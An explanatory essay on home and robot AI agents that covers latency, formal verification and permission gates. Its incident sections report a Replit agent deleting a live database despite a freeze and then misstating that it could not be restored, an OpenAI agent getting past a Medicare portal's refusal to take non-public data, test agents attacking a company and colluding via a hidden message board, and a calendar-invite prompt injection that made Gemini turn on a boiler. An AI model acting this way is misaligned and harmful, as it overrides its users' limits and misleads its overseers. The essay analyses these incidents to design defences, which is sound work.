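These models are now a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the latest reasoning model identifies key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee pours at 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late could spill nearly 50 millilitres. When asked which fifth of a task a robot had reached, the model was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Neither figure measures whether a robot would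 notice that somebody has left the room.

### Device, home server or cloud

A correct answer can arrive too late for a robot to use. To measure the effect of delay, the Gemini Robotics 1.5 team asked models five times a second whether a robot had finished a step, and scored each moment by the latest answer available. Slow models did badly because their answers described a scene that had already changed. Developers can limit how long the reasoning model works on each request, as Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* explains, but this loses some accuracy. Gemini Robotics ER 2 avoids part of this trade-off by planning the next step while the robot carries out the current one.

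Delay also depends on where the model runs. A designer can put it on the device, on a server in the home or in a company's data centre, and each choice has a different weakness.

| | On the device | Server in the home | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | No network delay | Short | Longer, and varies |
| Size of model | Small | Medium | Largest |
| Energy | Drains the battery | Uses household electricity | Device needs power mainly for its radio |
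| If the internet fails | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops |
| Suitable work | Balance, grasping, stopping | Routine decisions, private recordings | Unusual requests, long plans |

Molinari and Ciravegna list energy and privacy among the main obstacles to using these agents in everyday surroundings. Wearables have the tightest energy limit. If a pair of smart glasses has a one watt-hour battery, a processor that draws two watts will empty it in half an hour. Sending continuous video to a phone or the cloud also uses power, so running the model elsewhere doesn't solve the problem for an assistant like ContextAgent. A low-power motion sensor could wake the camera only when something moves, but the agent would then miss needs that involve no movement.

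A home server that draws 50 watts all year uses about 440 kilowatt-hours. A household that runs one mainly to save energy on heating should subtract that from the savings.

Some systems split a single model between the cloud and the robot. The blog post *Gemini Robotics* (dansuh17, 2025) describes the first version of Google DeepMind's model as a large model in the cloud with a small component on the robot that produces the actions. The company also offers a version that runs entirely on the robot, for places with slow or missing connections. Parada reports that developers can adapt this version to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

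A robot that loses its connection can't always stop safely. A wheeled robot can stop in a hallway, but a humanoid that cuts power to its motors in mid-step will fall over, and one holding a hot pan needs to put it down first. Such a robot therefore needs enough onboard computing to reach a safe position by itself. The house agent has an easier version of this problem, because an ordinary thermostat can keep controlling the heating when the connection fails.

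### How much of the old design has returned

Robots that use language models again have the main division from around 1990, between planning and control. A slow model plans and a faster one moves the robot, and they run at the same time so that planning doesn't delay movement. Gat gave the same reason for separating the deliberator from the controller, and engineers would have faced this problem with any planning technique. The structure of these robots therefore fits well with Botti's view that they are familiar agents with a new component.

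The boundaries between the layers have shifted, though. One reasoning model now does the work of both the sequencer and the deliberator, and the action model generates some reasoning of its own before it moves the robot. Gat wanted the fast layer to detect its own failures, but in the Gemini systems the reasoning model does much of this by checking video to see whether a step succeeded.

Stopping for people is the least settled part. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when somebody is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. A large model that may respond late or misread the image now controls what used to be a reflex. The company also uses conventional collision avoidance at a lower level. Version 2.5 added a method that steers the robot away from hazards as it moves. IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* ("Google's most powerful VLA robot model") credits this method with a 43% improvement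 in completing tasks safely around people. Brooks's principle that the lowest layer keeps working is a good one here, but his rule that higher layers can suppress it is not, because no plan should be able to override the reflex that stops the robot when Ruth puts her foot in its path.

What the robot can do between those reflexes is much less familiar. Tooth, a small robot from 1989, found foam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light. Its builders had to rewrite its program to give it any other job, whereas somebody can ask a Gemini robot to pack for London and then to sort the rubbish. This favours Su's view, because language lets the two models work together on tasks that nobody listed. But Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing. The newer robots can do a far wider range of tasks, but they haven't yet shown that reliability outside prepared settings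 like the Mercedes-Benz factories.

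## Who directs the agent, and can it be held to limits?

A robot's owner will want it to obey limits on its movements, such as stopping when somebody steps in front of it, and on its decisions, such as never spending money without asking or opening the front door to a stranger. Rao and Georgeff hoped in 1995 that designers could verify an agent's behaviour mathematically, and other researchers later did this for the decisions of BDI agents.

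### Checking every run of a program

Testing shows how an agent behaves only in the situations tried, while model checking uses a program to check whether a stated rule holds in every possible run of the agent. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to satellites, a car's cruise control and a simplified robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors.

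The robot moves around a grid of squares. If it has no belief that there is a human in its current square, it marks the square as empty and goes to one it hasn't checked. A designer might want the following rule to hold throughout:

$$B\,\text{found human} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,(B\,\text{is free} \lor I\,\text{make free})$$

Here $B$ means that the robot believes something, $I$ that it intends something, and $\Diamond$ that something is true at some future moment. A robot that finds a trapped person and then wanders off for good breaks the rule. The check runs roughly like this:

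1. The designer lists everything the sensors could report to the agent program, such as "human here" or "no human here".
2. The checker starts the program. Whenever a report could arrive, it saves the current state, picks one possible report and carries on.
3. In each new state, it reads the robot's beliefs and intentions, which the program stores explicitly.
4. When a run ends or returns to an earlier state, the checker goes back to a saved point and tries a different report.
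5. If some run breaks the rule, the programmer can see exactly how. If the checker has tried everything and found no such run, the rule holds.

This takes a lot of computing. With ten independent yes-or-no reports, 1,024 combinations could arrive at each step. The program must also have a finite number of states, or the search never ends. But the checker can examine the actual code that will control the robot. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends a BDI agent partly for this reason, and adds that the check doesn't slow the agent down because it happens beforehand.

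The rule is only about what the robot believes. If its sensor misses somebody under the rubble, the robot never believes it has found anyone, so it keeps the rule perfectly while the person stays buried. Dennis and colleagues make this restriction deliberately. They replace "nothing bad ever happens", which would require an accurate model of the whole world, with a claim about the agent's beliefs:

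$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Box\,B\,\neg\text{bad}$$

The symbol $\Box$ means "at all future moments" and $\neg$ means "not". A designer can extend the result by adding an assumption, for instance that the sensor detects anyone within one square, but must then show separately that the assumption is true.

In the house, a checker could prove that a BDI agent never returns the heating to its timer while it believes somebody is asleep on the sofa. But an agent that mistook Ruth's fall for her waking up would pass the check and fail to get her help.

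### Treating the language model as unpredictable

Nobody can check a large language model's choices in this way. A sentence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{100}$ possible forms, and the house agent reads far more than one sentence. The checker would also have nothing to inspect, because a language model's weights contain no named belief like the "someone is asleep" that a BDI program stores. Nor does anybody have a formula for "treats guests considerately". If the software draws tokens at random, any token with a probability above zero may eventually come up, so a rule containing "never" is hard to satisfy.

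Writing the limits into an agent's instructions helps, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to them. Dignum and Dignum observe that these agents often do badly when given several numerical limits at once, such as a temperature range, a nightly budget and a cutoff time for noise.

The model checkers' own method suggests a better place for the limits. Dennis and colleagues don't predict which sensor reports will arrive. They prove how the program behaves whatever arrives. A designer can treat the language model in the same way, as a source of proposals that might contain anything, and put a small ordinary program between it and the devices:

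```
when the model proposes an action:
    if the action is not on this agent's list:     refuse
    if any value is outside its fixed limits:      refuse
    if the action needs approval and has none:     ask the person named on the list
    if the person does not approve:                refuse
    save the old setting, run the action, record both
```

A checker could go through every proposal this gate might receive and prove that the gate never passes on a heating command above 23 degrees. The proof would still hold if the model were changed. It would not show that 23 degrees was right for Ruth, or that the heater worked as commanded.

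Robot researchers had a similar idea before language models. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explored how to build a "consequence engine", which assesses a robot's possible actions, so that a model checker could verify the engine itself.

### Four kinds of limit

The gate's list sets the agent's permissions, and keeping that list short is the simplest protection. If the house agent has no credentials for the front door, no misunderstanding or clever message can make it unlock the door through the normal controls. Tool descriptions don't provide this protection. Xiong and colleagues point out that an agent can learn from a description what a tool does and how to call it, but the description doesn't guarantee that a particular call is authorised or safe in the circumstances. They add that permission systems for MCP remain inconsistent, so companies depend heavily on their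 own isolation, records and approval steps.

Rule checks examine the values in a permitted action. For example, a rule may let the agent adjust the heating, but only between 17 and 23 degrees. Such checks work best on numbers, names and dates, and poorly for judging whether a message is tactful.

Reversible operations limit the damage when a permitted action turns out to be wrong. The gate can save a lamp's previous brightness, move a file to a bin for 30 days or hold an email for a minute before sending it. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that undo mechanisms matter most where an agent acts without review, because no person will catch the error first. But restoring a setting doesn't reverse the effects of the change, so if the host turns the heating back on at six, Ruth will still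 have spent the night in the cold.

The hardest limit to enforce is keeping the user's instructions separate from material the agent only reads. The house agent has to read calendars, emails and web pages, which all enter the same context window as the host's requests. Prompt injection is text in this material that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. Developers label the sources, as Codex does, and train models to take the labels into account. This makes the mistake less common but can't rule it out, because the agent's response to the text still depends on the model.

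A stronger arrangement, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. One reads the untrusted material but has no tools, while the other has tools but never sees the material. When an invitation arrives, the first model can fill in a title, a start time and an end time, which ordinary code displays or stores. The invitation could still give a false time, but no sentence in it would reach the model that controls the boiler. This makes the agent less helpful, because if Ruth's doctor writes to ask for her blood-pressure readings, somebody has to tell the agent to respond.

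### A deleted database

Agents cause harm by misunderstanding the user, obeying someone who has no authority over them, or going beyond the task the user authorised. These failures can look alike because each ends in an action the user did not want, but they need different remedies.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

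Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its restore function and worked on a mode that would let the agent discuss a project without changing it.

This incident fits misunderstanding the user better than the other two causes, because nobody had given the agent false orders and it was working on the right project for the right person. Lemkin's instruction was clear, though, and the agent failed to apply it, so the fit is imperfect. The agent's explanation that it had panicked doesn't establish the cause, since a model can generate a plausible account of an error without access to what caused it.

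It is clearer how to prevent this kind of failure than what caused it. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the agent's input. If the agent's credentials had covered only a development copy, the live records would have survived however it misread the instruction. A customer with one database needs such a deletion to be impossible, so a good average on Rabanser and colleagues' safety score would offer little reassurance.

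### An invitation that operated the boiler

The security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated the second cause in 2025, in *Invitation Is All You Need*. They sent a calendar invitation that contained instructions for Gemini, Google's assistant. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the invitation, and the instructions led it to turn off the lights, open the shutters and turn on the boiler in the user's home.

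The researchers staged the attack, so nobody was harmed, and they told Google about the problem months before publishing. Google said it had no evidence that anyone had used such an attack maliciously. It strengthened its detection of suspicious text and required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions.

Gemini interpreted the user's question correctly. It also had permission to operate the boiler, so a list of permitted actions would have let the command through. Nothing checked where the request came from. A designer could have the gate refuse any device command in a run that began with a question about the calendar, or block such commands once the model has read material from outside the household. The second rule would sometimes block commands the host wants, such as when the host asks the agent to read a recipe and preheat the oven.

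### The Medicare files

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent reached a portal that researchers use for aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal refused it some of the information and the agent got around the refusal. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

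The agent obtained non-public material, including internal file names. It also created a small test file on the server, although a research task required only reading. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. In September the government described the agent's contact with three other public websites as normal. According to documents released in November, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them.

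The delay in reporting caused as much anger as the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about four and five in the morning |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of earlier runs |
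| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists |

The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known if the company hadn't reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving unintended actions by its agents. OpenAI had begun that review after its test agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July. METR found that the agents in that episode cooperated through an unsanctioned message board.

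Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that this let the company alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but the alarm evidently didn't prevent the breach.

In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review, including mandatory reporting by AI companies. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government also plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties, and intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

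On the published facts, the agent had understood the question and no outsider was directing it. It exceeded its task by treating access to the data as part of finding the answer. Clearer wording might have helped a little, but a request to research medical spending doesn't normally need to rule out breaking into servers. A limit on OpenAI's side, such as a gate that let the agent fetch only public pages, would have been more useful. The portal's refusal was also a limit, but the agent's operator could not control how well an ageing government website enforced it.

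### Permissions for Ruth's visit

A household needs something simpler than a government inquiry, and the table below gives one possible set of permissions for the house while Ruth is staying. The gate enforces the right-hand column whatever the model outputs.

| Kind of action | Examples | Approval needed | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ordinary data | Temperature, lamp settings, sofa pad | None | Shared rooms only |
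| Read personal data | Ruth's age and habits, a log of her sleep | Ruth's, when she arrives | Access ends when she leaves |
| Reversible | Dim the lights, hold the heating for two hours | None | 17 to 23 degrees; some light stays on while the pad is pressed |
| Costly | Heat the room all night, order another blanket | The host's, above an agreed budget | Total spending for the visit |
| Irreversible | Unlock the front door, send a photograph of Ruth to her daughter | Each time: the host's for the door, Ruth's for the photograph | Exact recipient and content on screen; no answer means no |
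| Irreversible and urgent | Call an ambulance after a suspected fall | Agreed in advance with Ruth and the host | Speak to Ruth first, alert the host, then call after two minutes without a reply |

In the earlier trace, the agent could check the room's state, dim the lights and keep the heating on until 23:35 without asking anybody. Heating until seven in the morning, however, might exceed the budget. The agent could look up Ruth's age only if she had agreed.

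The last step of the trace is more awkward because the agent told the host that Ruth was asleep, and nobody can take back a disclosure once someone has read it. Under a strict reading of the table, the agent would have to wake Ruth to ask whether it may say she is asleep. The household therefore needs a standing exception that lets the agent tell the host what anyone in the living room could see. Most such tables will need a few exceptions like this, and people will discover some of them only by using the system.

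An action's category also depends on the situation. Dimming a lamp is easy to reverse while Ruth is asleep, but if she is walking towards the stairs, she may fall before anyone turns it up again. A designer should classify an action by the worst result it could plausibly have, and have the agent check the sensors again just before acting.

Refusing to act isn't always safe either. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that a home robot can endanger someone's life by failing to raise the alarm when they fall ill. If "no answer means no" applied to calling an ambulance, the agent would treat Ruth's silence after a fall as a refusal. The household has to decide before an emergency whether the agent may call without approval, because the person best placed to give it may be unconscious.

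### Guests and others without an account

The host owns the account, and most agents treat the account holder as the user. Codex, for example, has no level of authority for a guest. Ruth is a guest, so her authority falls between that of the user and that of an outsider like the sender of the calendar invitation. She should be able to turn on a light, but probably not to order furniture on the host's card.

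One workable division gives people authority over what affects them. Ruth decides about her own information and about the light and warmth in the room she is using, within the fixed limits. The host decides about money, doors and which devices the agent may control. If the host wants the heating off to save fuel and Ruth is cold, the agent should keep her warm until the two of them can talk. Other households would divide authority differently, and a designer cannot work out whose preference should prevail by collecting more data about lamps.

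The agent can't always tell who is speaking, and it can't consult someone who is asleep. Ordinary switches solve part of this problem. If the lamp and the thermostat still work by hand, and the agent leaves a manual change alone for the rest of the evening, Ruth can overrule the agent without an account or password, even if she doesn't know it exists. This also partly protects a resident whose partner holds the account and uses the devices to control or frighten them.

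Recording needs a stricter rule, because nobody can withdraw a recording once it has left the house. The host's approval shouldn't be enough to keep a log of Ruth's nights, since any agent that observes people raises privacy concerns. She needs to hear about the log in plain words when she arrives, and the house should still dim the lights for her if she refuses to be logged.

### How often to ask

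Evidence on how people treat repeated requests suggests that requiring approval for every action would make the house less safe. When Felt and colleagues studied Android phones in 2012, only 17% of participants paid attention to an application's permission requests during installation. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval, but the company warned that people stop looking closely.

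However, people can evidently still respond to a warning when it seems to signal real danger. Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of those about a website's security certificate, but only about a quarter of those about malware or phishing. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the warnings also differed in design and timing.

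Asking for approval less often may catch more mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose the house agent proposes 40 actions a day and one in 200 is harmful, which is one every five days. If the host has to approve all 40, gets bored and notices only 20% of the harmful ones, the other 80% go ahead. Suppose instead that the gate sends the host only the two riskiest proposals each day. If these include 80% of the harmful actions, and the host reads them properly and stops 80% of those, the household prevents 64% of the harm with a twentieth of the interruptions. The advantage disappears if the gate often fails to identify the risky actions.

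The host will also probably say yes if the model writes only "Send the usual update?" The gate should instead show the recipient, the message and any cost, taken directly from the tool call, because if the model has confused Sara with Satya, its summary will repeat the mistake. A single approval can cover a whole visit if it has a budget and an end date, which "Do whatever keeps Ruth comfortable" lacks.

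### What each view recommends

If Botti is right that these are familiar agents with a new component, developers should put that component behind access controls, transaction records and backups, as they would any other program that might fail. Replit took this kind of precaution when it separated its databases, and it didn't need a theory of language models to do so. Such precautions work well for databases and boilers, but they help less when the agent must judge whether a message would embarrass Ruth.

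Su's approach is more promising for that. An agent that predicts the result of an action before taking it, as WebDreamer does, might foresee the embarrassment and ask. An agent that learned a household's habits could also work out which approval requests the host finds pointless. But the gate should not let the agent use what it has learned to widen its own permissions, since an agent that misreads the household would then also relax the limits on its mistakes.

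Dignum and Dignum would keep the goals and permissions in a conventional agent and give the language model only particular jobs within it. They also want explicit roles and norms, which could record that Ruth is a guest and what a guest may decide, and they ask who is responsible for an agent's actions and how anyone can audit them. Their design takes the most work to build because somebody has to write all this down. The rules for the front door, the host's money and calling an ambulance are few enough to be worth writing. A household can reasonably let the model decide how bright a lamp should be while an elderly aunt is asleep, and keep a manual switch on the wall.
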